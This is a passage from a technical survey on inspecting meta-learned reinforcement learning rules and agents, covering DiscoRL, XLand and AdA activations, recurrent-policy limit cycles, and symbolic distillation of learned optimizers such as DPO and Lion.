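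The researchers also tested whether the predictions converge. Temporal-difference learning provably converges when an agent stores a separate estimate for each state, but LPG has no such guarantee, so its predictions could in principle cycle or diverge. When LPG updated two different random sets of predictions, both reached almost the same values, on average, across 128 grid worlds. This suggests that the predictions have a stable meaning in those grid worlds, but it does not prove that they converge elsewhere. LPG's agents later beat human scores on 14 Atari games but settled early on a poor policy in *Yars' Revenge*, and the grid-world tests do not explain either result.

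### What DiscoRL's predictions contain

DiscoRL, which Oh and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, applies the same idea to much harder environments. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* gives its scale and outlines four analyses of its predictions. Meta-training on 57 Atari games used 128 agents and 1,024 TPU cores for 64 hours. The resulting rule, Disco57, reached an interquartile mean score of 13.86, which beat the published hand-designed rules. (This is the average of the middle half of the scores, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player.)

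In one analysis, the predictions often spiked before important events such as large rewards. A value function would also rise before a large reward, so the spikes alone do not show that DiscoRL found anything new.

Another analysis used gradients to find which parts of the observation affect each output. The gradient for a pixel measures how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. The discovered predictions depended on different regions than the policy and value estimates did, which suggests that they are not copies of either. However, gradients only measure the effect of small changes, so a region with small gradients may still matter.

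Probing indicates more clearly what is new about the predictions. They contained information about large rewards and about the future entropy of the policy, which measures how evenly the agent will spread its probability over its actions. With two actions, the entropy is 1 bit if they are equally likely and 0.47 bits if their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Two states with the same value can differ in future entropy, so this is good evidence that the predictions are more than a value function.

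In the remaining analysis, the researchers tested whether the rule uses the predictions by changing those for future steps and measuring the effect on the current targets. If a hand-designed rule has the target r + 0.9·v′, raising the next value v′ by 0.1 raises the target by 0.09. The same change has no effect in a rule without bootstrapping. DiscoRL's targets changed substantially, so the rule bootstraps. This is the strongest of the four results because, unlike the probes, it comes from intervening on the rule's own inputs.

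The probes show that the predictions contain information about future entropy, and the intervention shows that the rule uses the predictions, but the rule might be using other information in them. To test whether it uses the entropy information, researchers could change only the part of a prediction from which a probe recovers entropy, then check how the targets respond. Chlon and colleagues did something similar when they copied coin counts from one run of a language model into another.

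Setting all of the rule's prediction inputs to zero is a cruder test of whether the rule needs them. If agents then learn badly, the cause may be the lost information, or it may be that the meta-network never received inputs like these in training. A set of probabilities, for instance, can never be all zeros. Substituting predictions from unrelated moments of play would keep the inputs realistic while removing most of their relevance.

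### What the analyses leave out

None of these results describes the rule itself, meaning the function that turns a stretch of experience into targets. An inspector could hold everything else constant and plot the policy target against one reward, as Maheswaranathan and colleagues plotted a learned optimizer's step against the gradient. But each plot would cover only one combination of the other inputs, and DiscoRL takes in whole sequences of long vectors. (Researchers did manage to turn a much simpler learned rule into a formula, called Discovered Policy Optimisation.)

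Some of the rule's structure is known because people designed it, including the kinds of output, the distance D and the auxiliary losses. The outer loop improved the rule through many small changes within this design, so it could not have found a rule that needed a different design. This leaves an inspector with fewer possibilities to consider, but a large LSTM can still represent a huge range of rules.

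The analyses also leave out the part of the rule that adapts over an agent's lifetime. Luo and Li (2026) point out in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* that freezing the rule's weights does not freeze its internal state, which includes a recurrent component. Two agents with identical recent experience and predictions could therefore receive different targets because their earlier histories differed. Researchers could study this by saving the rule's state early and late in a lifetime, giving both copies the same recorded experience, and comparing the targets. Oh and colleagues made their agents, environments and meta-learning fully deterministic, which should make such comparisons easier.

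A prediction may also mean different things in different agents. The agents share the rule, but each learns its own mapping from observations to y and z, so a probe trained on one game may fail on another. Even a reliable probe for large rewards would not show whether an agent seeks reward, because an agent acting from habit could predict reward just as well.

### Later tests of the released rule

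Oh and colleagues released the weights of a second rule, Disco103, meta-trained on the Atari games and 46 other environments. Outside researchers have since tested it, but the studies from November 2026 described here do not explain how its meta-network computes targets.

*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) used DiscoRL's rule only for comparison and followed DiscoRL's procedure to meta-train a new rule on 16 games whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks. In each game, the agent lost reward whenever it departed from a randomly generated strategy, and a second random network scored the state it reached. The new rule did better than its untrained version on all 26 test games, but DQN, a standard hand-designed algorithm, beat it on most of them.

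The table gives average scores on the six human-designed games after 4 million steps. Higher is better.

| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.42 | 3.48 | 1.55 | 9.18 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

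Breakout was one of the games in Disco103's meta-training, but in Gaspard's test the rule was hardly better than an untrained one. Gaspard's agents were much smaller than DiscoRL's and received the console's memory instead of images. They also trained for only 4 million steps, compared with 20 to 200 million for agents in DiscoRL's meta-training. Testing a rule in an environment therefore covers only the kind of agent and length of training used.

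GREMLIN could be useful to inspect because it took only about 616 GPU-hours to meta-train. Gaspard meta-trained it once, and repeating the run from different random weights would show whether the predictions come to contain the same information each time or whether different rules achieve the same result, as Confavreux and colleagues found for synapses.

Luo and Li studied Disco103 more closely, mostly by testing how its agents behaved. They trained these agents alongside partners that were also learning, a situation absent from Disco103's single-agent meta-training. In a short navigation task, the pair's score rose by 1.07. But when they paired the trained Disco103 agent with its partner's original, untrained policy, the score was 0.12 lower than before training. Nearly all of the gain had come from the partner or from the two adapting to each other.

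Their results in *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game, are harder to interpret. With ten unfamiliar partners, Disco103's agents scored 9.96 on average, against 2.99 for agents trained by MAPPO, a hand-designed algorithm. Luo and Li attribute this to greater flexibility, since MAPPO's agents spent 28 per cent of the time blocking or colliding with these partners, compared with 13 per cent for Disco103's. However, Disco103's agents may instead have scored higher because training changed them less. Both kinds of agent scored about 13 with the same partners before training, and Disco103's agents learned much less of the task, scoring 2.81 with their own training partners, against 18.49 for MAPPO's.

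Luo and Li also measured one of the agents' predictions and found it almost uniform, with an entropy of 8.485 nats. They describe the prediction as having 600 categories, but the maximum entropy for 600 categories is about 6.40 nats, and 8.485 would require about 4,840. Their ablation is more informative. Removing the loss that trains this prediction lowered the policy's entropy by 0.228, so the agents explored less. If the prediction was nearly uniform, as they report, training it may have helped by steadying the agent's learning and not through anything it predicted, so damage from an ablation is weak evidence about what a prediction means.

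A rule with simpler outputs is easier to study. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DUOS, a separate rule meta-trained for two-player games. In a coin-collecting grid game, DUOS outputs a multiplier on REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient update. The multiplier stayed close to 1, so the rule had learned to do almost exactly what REINFORCE does. Lee and colleagues could see this directly from the output because they had chosen what it would mean.

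In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, DUOS changes the probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. Each player earns more in a single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When DUOS played an opponent that improved its own policy without anticipating DUOS's updates, both began by cooperating about half the time. After 50 matches, the opponent cooperated in 92.9 per cent of rounds and DUOS in 16.4 per cent. When two copies of DUOS played each other, they ended by cooperating 99.8 per cent of the time.

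Lee and colleagues then replayed the lifetimes against the simpler opponent, but had DUOS use its final policy from the first match onwards. The opponent cooperated in only 14.1 per cent of rounds. The exploitation had depended on how DUOS's policy changed during the lifetime, so an inspector who examined only the final policy would have missed how the exploitation came about.

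## Looking inside agents trained on broad sets of tasks

Most of the learners described so far trained on one narrow family of tasks, such as bandits or mazes. An agent that can play billions of different games is harder to inspect, because nobody can compute the Bayes-optimal behaviour for so many tasks as a comparison. But an inspector can still work out what the agent needs to remember, which is whatever affects its best action but is missing from its current inputs.

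### What the inputs leave out

Alver and Precup make this idea precise by treating all the tasks together as one large environment that the agent can only partly observe. Its full state is a pair (o, i), where o is what the agent observes and i identifies the current task. The agent never receives i, so it has to keep a belief about i that it updates from its observations and rewards.

Besides the two-version bandit, they tested a corridor with a reward at the left or right end. The RL² agent had two attempts in each corridor. It searched for the reward on the first and walked straight to it on the second. The comparison agent without lasting memory, set up as in the bandit, behaved the same way.

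Alver and Precup also use this view to explain failures that other researchers had reported. For example, an RL² agent that had learned to walk a simulated ant robot forwards could not walk it backwards. They argue that the agent's belief could not cover a task absent from training. They also argue that RL² does badly when rewards are rare because the agent cannot update its belief without a reward. This can't be the whole explanation, because a missing reward is evidence too. An agent that finds nothing at the left end of the corridor should conclude that the reward is at the right end.

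An agent doesn't need to hold its goal in memory if its designers supply the goal as an input. This matters for the best-known attempt to look inside a broadly capable agent.

### DeepMind's XLand agents

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents in XLand, a simulated 3D environment that generates its own landscapes and games. A goal in XLand is a logical combination of simple relations, such as "hold a purple sphere, or be near a yellow sphere while seeing the opponent". Each alternative is called an "option", and all the relations in an option have to be true at once. An episode lasts 900 steps (two minutes), and the agent earns a reward of 1 for every step on which its goal is satisfied.

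The agent receives a first-person image, the forces on any object it is holding, and its own goal. It does not receive its reward or the other players' goals. During an episode it therefore has to find out how the world is laid out, what the other players are doing, and whether its goal is currently satisfied.

Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents, with each new generation starting by imitating the best agent of the previous one. An automated process chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent. The final agent obtained some reward on 95 per cent of the test tasks, none of which it had trained on. This is a low bar, since one rewarded step out of 900 is enough. The remaining tasks were impossible even for people, mostly because they required making another player hold an object or stand on a particular floor.

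### What the researchers could read from its activations

Stooke and colleagues studied the agent's internal states by recording 30,000 episodes on test tasks. They took activations from three parts of the network: the LSTM that serves as its memory, a module that encodes the goal, and a "goal attention" module that combines the two and whose output is used to choose the agent's actions.

For each part, the researchers trained a Kohonen network, a flat map of points that each stand for a region of the activation space. Every recorded activation pulls the nearest point and its neighbours on the map towards itself, so similar activations end up close together on the map. The researchers built the maps without labels, and only then calculated, for each point, how often a property such as "the agent is holding an object" was true of the activations nearest to it.

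They counted a property as present if these labels predicted it with a balanced accuracy of at least 0.8. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy when the property is true and the accuracy when it is false, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Property | Where the maps showed it | What the design already supplied |
|---|---|---|
| It is early in the episode | LSTM and goal attention | Nothing directly |
| The agent is holding an object | LSTM and goal attention | An input with the forces on a held object |
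| How many options the goal has | Goal encoding only | The goal itself |
| More than one relation still has to change | Goal encoding and goal attention | The goal, and trained predictions of its relations |
| The goal is currently satisfied | Goal attention | The goal, and trained predictions of its relations |
| The state of every relation in the goal, including unused options | None of the three | Trained predictions of these relations |

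A single point on a map was enough to predict each of four properties with a balanced accuracy of over 0.75: being early in the episode, expecting a high reward, having satisfied the goal, and having more than one relation left to change.

A score of 0.8 is weaker than it sounds when the property is rare. Suppose the goal is satisfied in 100 of 1,000 frames, and the map is right 80 per cent of the time both when the goal is satisfied and when it isn't. It will flag 80 of the 100 frames correctly but also flag 180 of the other 900 by mistake, so most of its flags will be wrong.

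A Kohonen map never trains on the property in question, so its successes are harder to dismiss as a reservoir effect than those of a flexible probe, but its failures are weaker evidence that the information is absent. Stooke and colleagues take the last row of the table as a sign that the agent attends mainly to the option it is pursuing, but a map with only two dimensions could easily miss information that a trained probe would find.

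### How much of this the designers built in

The agent's activations show whether its goal is satisfied, even though it never receives its reward as an input. Stooke and colleagues conclude that the agent works this out from the image and the goal. However, an extra training loss taught the network to predict, from the LSTM's output, which of the goal's relations were currently true. Putting those predictions into the goal's logical formula is enough to determine whether the goal is satisfied.

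The goal enters the network after the LSTM, so the LSTM never receives it. An inspector who searched the agent's memory for its goal would therefore find at most indirect traces, such as a record that the agent had walked towards a yellow sphere.

The design also lets researchers follow how the agent chooses between options. For each option, the goal attention module estimates how much reward the agent would get by pursuing only that option until the end of the episode. An agent can always ignore every option but one, so the value of the whole goal should be at least that of its best option. On goals with several options, the agent's estimates met this condition about 90 per cent of the time.

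The accuracy scores pool whole episodes, so they do not show when a quantity becomes readable, but a few case studies do. In one, the estimate for putting a black pyramid on an orange floor was at first closest to the estimate for the whole goal. About 2.5 seconds in, a yellow sphere came into view, and the estimate for putting the pyramid near a yellow sphere rose sharply. This happened before the agent carried the pyramid to the sphere, so an inspector watching the estimates could have predicted the change of target.

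The estimates were less helpful in another episode, in which the agent had to arrange three cubes. It shuffled them for about 50 seconds until they happened to satisfy the goal. It then stopped, although its internal state and value estimate still did not look like those of a successful agent.

The researchers also changed the goal partway through an episode, which never happened in training. On 500 simple tasks, the agent did almost exactly as well on the new goal as when they wiped its memory at the moment of the change, so the old goal had apparently left nothing in memory that interfered with the new one. Reading this agent's goal input is a good way to find out what it is pursuing, but this would not work for goals that are not given as inputs.

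### AdA and the rules it has to discover

Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, extended XLand with rules that an agent may have to discover. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. During training, their Adaptive Agent (AdA) had one to six trials at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world reset before each trial, but AdA kept its memory until the last one ended, so a lifetime covers all the trials. AdA received its goal, its latest reward, and the time and number of trials remaining.

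When AdA was given more trials, its score on the last trial rose on over 80 per cent of test tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players. In one of these, the agent has to hold a black cube that does not exist at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube, and another destroys the objects needed to make it. AdA tried different combinations in the early trials and then repeated the successful one more efficiently, so its memory must hold information about which combination works.

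Bauer and colleagues studied this memory mainly by changing its type and size. A plain recurrent network failed to adapt, but adding attention over its past activations recovered most of the performance of AdA's transformer. In the standard version, each of the transformer's six layers stores activations from the last 300 steps, the length of the longest trials. By the fifth such trial, the memory no longer holds any entries from the first. But each layer reads what the layer below has stored, so information can persist for up to about 1,800 steps. Anyone looking for what AdA learned in its first trial would therefore have to find it in entries from later trials.

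Passing information along this way seems to lose some of it. Five trials last at most 1,500 steps, yet scores after five trials kept improving as the researchers extended the memory's reach from 1,800 to 4,200 steps. They also trained a version on up to 24 trials per task, which kept improving for longer, especially with a larger memory. They conclude that AdA combines knowledge from many trials rather than relying only on the latest.

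AdA appears to ignore how many trials it will get, which is one of its inputs. Its scores on the first trial were almost identical whether that trial was the only one or the first of eight. A Bayes-optimal agent may accept a lower reward early on if it has time to use what it learns, as in the bandit with two pulls remaining. Bauer and colleagues suggest that such exploration may not increase total reward in these tasks, or that training made AdA favour immediate reward by rewarding every trial and discounting later rewards. AdA could still behave differently in the two cases and get the same score, but changing one input at a time is a simple way to find out which ones matter.

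The researchers also wrote to AdA's memory indirectly, by letting a teacher control AdA's body during the first trial while AdA received the usual observations. AdA then scored higher than it did without the demonstration, whatever the number of trials, although its training had included no demonstrations. AdA can therefore learn from actions it did not choose.

These experiments don't show how the memory represents a hidden rule. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025) proposes probing agents repeatedly as they play unfamiliar games to track how their internal models change, and notes that the right method depends heavily on the agent's architecture. For a transformer like AdA, one option would be to block its access to selected memories, as Fang and Rajan did with their transformer, and check whether it retries a combination that had already failed.

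### Loops in the hidden state

A recurrent network has no separate memories to block, but researchers can study its state as a dynamical system. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents trained in the style of RL². Some agents navigated random 10 × 10 mazes and saw only the 3 × 3 area around them. Others played Procgen games, which are arcade-style games with automatically generated levels. The agents kept their memory over repeated attempts at the same maze or level. The study covered three architectures (simple recurrent networks, GRUs and the newer Mamba) and two training methods (a standard policy-gradient algorithm and an evolutionary one).

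Once an agent had settled on a way to solve its task, its hidden state followed a closed loop, returning after each attempt to within about 0.00001 of where it started. Li and colleagues identify these loops as limit cycles, repeating paths that a system returns to after a small disturbance. Fixed points, such as those of the learned optimizers, are the simpler case.

To test whether the loops are stable, the researchers ran each agent twice, with a tiny change to the starting point of the second run. If δₖ is the distance between the two runs after k steps, their measure is essentially

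λ = (1/K)·[log(δ₁/δ₀) + log(δ₂/δ₁) + … + log(δ_K/δ_{K−1})] = (1/K)·log(δ_K/δ₀).

A negative λ means that the runs came back together. For example, if the distance falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 over K = 1,000 steps, λ is about −0.0046. λ was consistently negative for trained agents and positive for untrained networks. Li and colleagues plot this comparison for three combinations of task, architecture and training method. They also disturbed the hidden states of agents in many other games, and most recovered quickly. The exceptions included *Bossfight* and *Bigfish*, where moving enemies or fish prevent the agent from repeating the same short routine.

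Any system that forgets its past will settle into a loop if its input repeats, so a loop alone is not a sign of learning. For example, under the rule h′ = 0.5·h + u, where u alternates between 1 and 0, h ends up alternating between 4/3 and 2/3 from any starting value.

The researchers therefore applied a stricter test. They started a trained network from 100,000 random states and repeatedly fed it the observations from a recorded run. Most of the resulting loops produced the wrong actions, so they could not have continued in the real environment. A few produced the actions that lead to those observations, and these self-sustaining loops appeared only in trained networks.

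Li and colleagues also prove that a network with repeating input converges to a unique loop within any region where the network always brings nearby states closer together. They checked for this contraction at 50 points along one maze agent's loop, which supports the proof's assumption but does not verify it for a whole region. The proof cannot apply to the network's entire state space, because the 100,000 starting states led to many different loops under the same input.

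### What a loop reveals about behaviour

Li and colleagues report that the geometry of the loops mirrors the agents' behaviour. They turned each route into a grid of numbers that are highest on the route and fall with distance from it, so similar routes have similar grids. They represented each loop by its average hidden state, so the comparison concerns where a loop lies in the state space rather than its shape.

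Loops that were close together usually belonged to similar routes. The correlation between the distances separating loops and the distances separating their routes was 0.95 for a Mamba agent in mazes, and 0.85 and 0.75 for Mamba and GRU agents, respectively, in the game *Jumper*. The loops' positions also reflected the length and direction of the routes, so an inspector could estimate both from the average state.

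As a control, the researchers generated random states that produced the same actions as a trained agent, and found a much weaker match. But these states had no memory of earlier observations. An untrained recurrent network that received the same observations would have been a fairer comparison, because the reservoir effect might also have given it similar states for similar routes.

The strongest evidence comes from transplanting memories. Maze agents with an empty memory typically took about 250 steps to settle on a good route. Agents given the hidden state from a loop they had already settled into took about 50. They still took about 50 when the researchers kept only the directions in the state space that best matched the routes and randomised the rest, but took about 250 when the researchers randomised those directions and kept the rest. The agents therefore use the information in these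 directions to find their way.

Few studies follow an internal change through to its later effects. *RolloutFaith* (2026) identifies this gap in recent tests of visual world models, which are networks that predict how a scene will develop. According to the paper, the tests check what a model encodes or how its outputs respond to outside changes, but they don't alter an internal state once and track the predictions that follow.

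The transplants show what a maze agent has learned by the end of its lifetime, but not how it learned it. Li and colleagues leave the question of how the agent gets from its initial state to the loop for future work. It is also unclear whether the transplanted state holds a route or a destination. Researchers could test this by blocking the usual route after a transplant. An agent that had stored only the route would have to start exploring again, while one that had stored the destination might head towards it another way.

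## Replacing a learned rule with a formula or a program

Transplanting a hidden state shows that the agent uses it, but doesn't give an inspector a rule to read. Researchers have two main ways to get a readable rule. In symbolic distillation, they train a neural network and then fit a formula to its behaviour. Alternatively, they can search over formulas or programs from the start, as in the searches for plasticity rules, so that there is no network to translate.

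### How symbolic regression works

Ordinary regression adjusts the numbers in a fixed formula. Symbolic regression also searches for the form of the formula. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, apply it to parts of trained networks, roughly as follows:

1. Run the network and record its inputs and outputs.
2. Choose the allowed operations, such as +, × and tanh, and generate a population of formulas.
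3. Repeatedly change formulas at random, swap parts between them, simplify them and tune their constants.
4. Keep the most accurate formula found at each length, counting every operation, variable and constant.
5. Choose a formula from this list by weighing accuracy against length.

The one-unit optimizer described earlier shows what can go wrong in the last step. With its state held at zero, its update is −0.01·tanh(g), which has a length of four, while the formula −0.01·g has a length of three. If the recorded gradients are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the shorter formula has an R² of about 0.997, so a search that favours short formulas could easily choose it. But the shorter formula doesn't clip the update, so at a gradient of 10 its update is ten times too large.

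### Distilling learned optimizers

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, used symbolic regression on recurrent optimizers. Their formulas have no hidden state, so they take in the last 20 gradients instead. An LSTM optimizer that had trained small digit classifiers gave

Δx = 0.013·e^(−0.835·asinh(t))·[erfc(sinh(gₜ) + Σ cᵢ·tanh(gₜ₋ᵢ)) − 1],

where t is time and the cᵢ are 20 fitted constants. The sum acts as momentum. The bracket always stays between −1 and 1, so it clips large updates. If t counts steps, the first factor at step 100 is about 15 per cent of its value at step 10. Maheswaranathan and colleagues had found the same three mechanisms by studying optimizers as dynamical systems.

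To measure fidelity, Zheng and colleagues first tried to recover known rules, and got an R² of 1.0 for gradient descent, 0.97 for momentum and 0.89 for Adam. The R² for their best learned optimizer was 0.88. They also used the formulas in place of the networks to train a deeper classifier than the optimizers had been trained on. The best optimizer's loss rose only from 0.08 to 0.09, but another's rose from 0.19 to 0.33, with a lot of variation between runs.

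One of the known rules included the term e^g, where g is an earlier gradient, but the search returned 1 + g instead. The two terms are close at g = 0.1 (1.105 and 1.1) but far apart at g = 3 (about 20 and 4). The R² for the whole rule was still 0.98.

The researchers then tuned the coefficients of their best formula while it trained a larger image classifier. The classifier reached 95.40 per cent accuracy, against 95.31 per cent with the best setting of ordinary gradient descent. This is a useful way to make an optimizer, but the tuned formula no longer describes the network it was derived from.

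### A formula written by hand

Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, distilled a reinforcement learning rule by looking at plots. They started from PPO, a standard algorithm that uses two numbers for each action an agent has taken. The ratio r is the action's new probability divided by its old one. The advantage A measures how much better the action was than expected. PPO raises r for good actions until it passes a threshold such as 1.2, and lowers r for bad actions until it passes a threshold such as 0.8.

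The researchers replaced this limit with a small network that outputs a penalty, f(r, A), which the rule subtracts from r·A. They started the network close to PPO and meta-trained it on a simulated walking robot. Because all of its inputs come from r and A, they could plot the whole function on a flat map. They then wrote a formula that reproduced its two main features:

- if A ≥ 0, f = ReLU[(r − 1)·A − 2·tanh((r − 1)·A/2)];
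- if A < 0, f = ReLU[log(r)·A − 0.6·tanh(log(r)·A/0.6)],

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. They called the resulting algorithm Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO).

Suppose that A = 1 and the action's probability has risen by half. PPO no longer pushes the probability up, while DPO still does so with 94 per cent of its initial strength. At A = 4 this falls to 42 per cent, which limits the influence of extreme advantages that may be estimation errors. If A = −1 and the probability has halved, DPO pushes it back up, which helps keep the agent from abandoning the action too soon. Agents trained with either the learned network or the formula kept exploring more than PPO's agents.

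Lu and colleagues judged how closely DPO reproduces the network by comparing the plots and the agents' rewards, and did not report a numerical error. DPO matched the network's performance, and both beat PPO in most of the environments. The formula captures what made the learned rule work well, but leaves out sharp spikes in the network's gradient near r = 1. Adding the spikes did not improve performance, and Lu and colleagues suspect that they are artifacts of the architecture.

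This network was unusually easy to distil because it had only two underlying inputs and started from a known rule. Like DiscoRL's meta-network, the formula does not determine what an agent will pursue. It would train the robot to run or to fall over, whichever earned reward.

### Lion

For Lion, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, searched over programs directly. They started from AdamW, a version of Adam, and used evolution to insert, delete and change lines of code. Each candidate had to train a small model, which took up to 20 minutes. Good programs are rare. The best of more than two million random ones was still much worse than AdamW. The full search took about 3,000 TPU-days and, after simplification, produced this rule:

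- c = 0.9·m + 0.1·g;
- Δw = −η·(sign(c) + λ·w);
- m′ = 0.99·m + 0.01·g.

Here w is a weight, g its gradient, m a running average of past gradients, η the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero.

There was no source network, so fidelity here means how closely the simplified rule matches the program that the search found. Software removed lines that had no effect, and the researchers made the remaining simplifications by hand. Some of their changes were exact, such as replacing m/√(m²) with sign(m), but they removed two other functions because performance didn't drop without them.

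The discovered program also updates its average in two stages, with constants of 0.899 and 1.109. Together, these stages set the new average to 0.997 times the old average plus 0.003 times the gradient, which gives a memory of about 330 steps. Lion's constant of 0.99 gives a memory of about 100 steps. The published rule therefore closely resembles the discovered one but is not equivalent to it.

*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) also found sign-based updates in a separate search, which is some evidence that they are not just a product of one particular search. Its runs lasted only 500 steps, so its other settings may not suit longer training.

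### Comparing the methods

Goldie and colleagues compared five ways of producing a reinforcement learning rule: training a neural network, copying it into another of the same size, copying it into a network half as wide, distilling it into a formula, and having a language model (GPT o3-mini) write code. The language model started from a hand-designed rule and revised its code after seeing how well each attempt performed.

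They applied these methods to five learned rules, including LPO, the network that Lu and colleagues turned into DPO, and LPG, whose predictions turned out to contain value estimates. The five also include "No Features", a simple learned optimizer, and OPEN, a more complex one that also receives inputs such as a parameter's depth in the network and how far training has progressed. Most of the meta-training used either the walking robot or four simplified arcade games, and the main tests covered ten environments.

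| Learned rule | Inputs | Distilled formula | Language model's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPO | 2, in several transformed versions | About as good as the network | Worse in training environments, best in new ones |
| No Features | 8 | Poor; one version produced invalid numbers in new environments | Best in both |
| OPEN, without memory | 20 | Failed | Failed |
| OPEN, with memory | 20 per step | Not tried | Better than the network in new environments, but close to Adam |
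| LPG, with memory | 19 per step | Not tried | Not tried, for lack of a suitable starting rule |

Distillation thus worked for the rule with the fewest inputs. Giving a formula 20 steps of LPG's inputs, as Zheng and colleagues did with gradients, would require 380 variables, and DiscoRL's inputs are larger still. Copying a network into another of the same size often slightly improved performance in new environments, but the copy is no easier to read. The researchers produced each rule only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

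They fitted the formulas to the networks' outputs on artificial inputs, measured the squared error, and then tested the formulas by training agents. They always chose the most accurate formula over shorter ones because it produced better agents. They rated the chosen formulas as less interpretable than the language model's code because this choice left many constants in them. They also doubt Chen and colleagues' suggestion that symbolic rules generalise better.

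The printed formulas are still worth reading. The one distilled from OPEN on the walking robot is approximately

−0.00041·(1 + 0.3·random number).

The current gradient does not appear in it, so anyone can see that this optimizer will not learn.

The formula distilled from LPO on the arcade games lacks LPO's theoretical guarantee that updates will not make the agent worse. That guarantee depends on the penalty having zero slope at r = 1, but for A = 1, the formula's slope just above that point is about 0.57. The formula's agents still performed about as well as the network's.

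### Programs written by language models

Language models usually propose sensible code, so tens of candidates can be enough for a program search. Their proposals also tend to stay close to familiar algorithms. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson banned several standard mechanisms, including actor-critic designs and bootstrapping. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus then wrote and recombined complete update rules over ten generations.

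The best two rules came from GPT-5.2. Both learn a model of the environment, use it to plan a few steps ahead and train the policy on the results. One scored 248 on a simulated swimming task, where PPO scored 95. On a walking task it scored only 1,604, while SAC, another standard algorithm, scored 4,595. These are the best scores reached during each training run, and performance often fell afterwards. The researchers consider the rules new combinations of existing ideas, which makes their parts easier to recognise.

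*RLDiscover* (2026) evolves the code of PPO, SAC and DQN. It reports that independent searches produced similar mechanisms, such as value targets that change as training progresses. Their repeated appearance makes these mechanisms more trustworthy, as it did for the recurring features of plasticity rules.

Since these programs have no source to match, the best test is how they perform on problems the search never used. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoGen to provide such tests. It can generate about 99 billion tasks by varying the datasets and the parts of an algorithm that an AI agent may rewrite. The agent develops its algorithm on some datasets, and DiscoGen then evaluates the algorithm on hidden ones.

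Three open-weight models, all well behind today's best, produced working code in 55 to 71 per cent of attempts when they had to write one part of an algorithm, and in 18 to 41 per cent when they had to write every part. On a chess-style rating scale, the standard algorithms led the best model by 98 points on the visible datasets and by 146 on the hidden ones. The larger gap on the hidden datasets is a sign of overfitting. Reading the code sometimes revealed the cause, such as an array size that fitted only the visible datasets.

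### What readable rules can hide

A language model's explanation of its code can omit the code's most important effect. In the comparison by Goldie and colleagues, the model's best replacement for LPO on the arcade games computes a penalty by multiplying A by a factor that is never negative, then replacing any negative result with zero. The only explanation in the code comment is that this keeps the penalty from being negative. But bad actions have negative A, so their penalty is always zero, and the rule lacks PPO's limit on how far one update can reduce their probability.

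The model's OPEN program for the walking robot multiplies each update by 1 − l, where l rises from 0 in the network's first layer to 1 in its last. The last layer therefore never changes, which may be one reason the program failed. Both problems are easy to find by working through the code, but a reader who relied on the comments would probably miss them.

Other effects are harder to discover. In Lion, if a weight's absolute value exceeds 1/λ, the decay term outweighs the sign term and the weight shrinks whatever the gradient is. According to *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (2025), researchers did not fully understand Lion's theory until later work showed that Lion minimises the loss while keeping every weight within this limit. Dong, Li and Lin (2024) then proved how fast Lion converges under stated assumptions in *Convergence Rate Analysis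 of LION*.

Lion's sign function also makes it sensitive to small differences in the gradient. If m = 0.5, a gradient of −4.4 moves the weight down by η and a gradient of −4.6 moves it up by η, ignoring decay. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) notes that these jumps can prevent some models from converging, and describes a smoother version. You also can't tell from the code how well the trained models will generalise. Chen and colleagues found that one image classifier had a higher training error with Lion than with AdamW, yet was about two percentage points more accurate on new images.

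Interactions between a rule's parts are also hard to predict. Sygkounas and colleagues gave one of their evolved planning rules a standard value estimate, which accounts for rewards beyond the planning horizon. Peak scores fell on all three tasks they tested, though results varied less between runs.

A formula can outperform the network it came from. Tan and colleagues distilled a formula from a network that predicted a chaotic system. The network was more accurate on the path it had trained on, but the formula was much more accurate on average over 200 new paths. An inspector who used the formula to find where the network fails would therefore have missed the network's errors on the new paths. To test how well a formula describes a network, researchers should look for inputs on which the two disagree, and run each for a whole lifetime, since small differences at each step can add up.

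## Convergence proofs and safeguards for learned optimizers

A learned optimizer's errors can grow at every step on an unfamiliar problem. In *Learning Acceleration Algorithms for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization with Certified Robustness*, Sambharya, Bok and colleagues (2025) learned the step sizes and momentum values for 30 steps of sparse coding, which reconstructs a signal from a limited number of measurements by assuming that most of its entries are zero. On problems like those in training, the learned version took an average of 22 steps to bring the loss within 0.0001 of its minimum, compared with 60 for Nesterov's method, a standard hand-designed algorithm. But when the researchers tripled the variance of the signals' nonzero entries, the same learned steps left the loss at least eight orders of magnitude further from its minimum than at the start.

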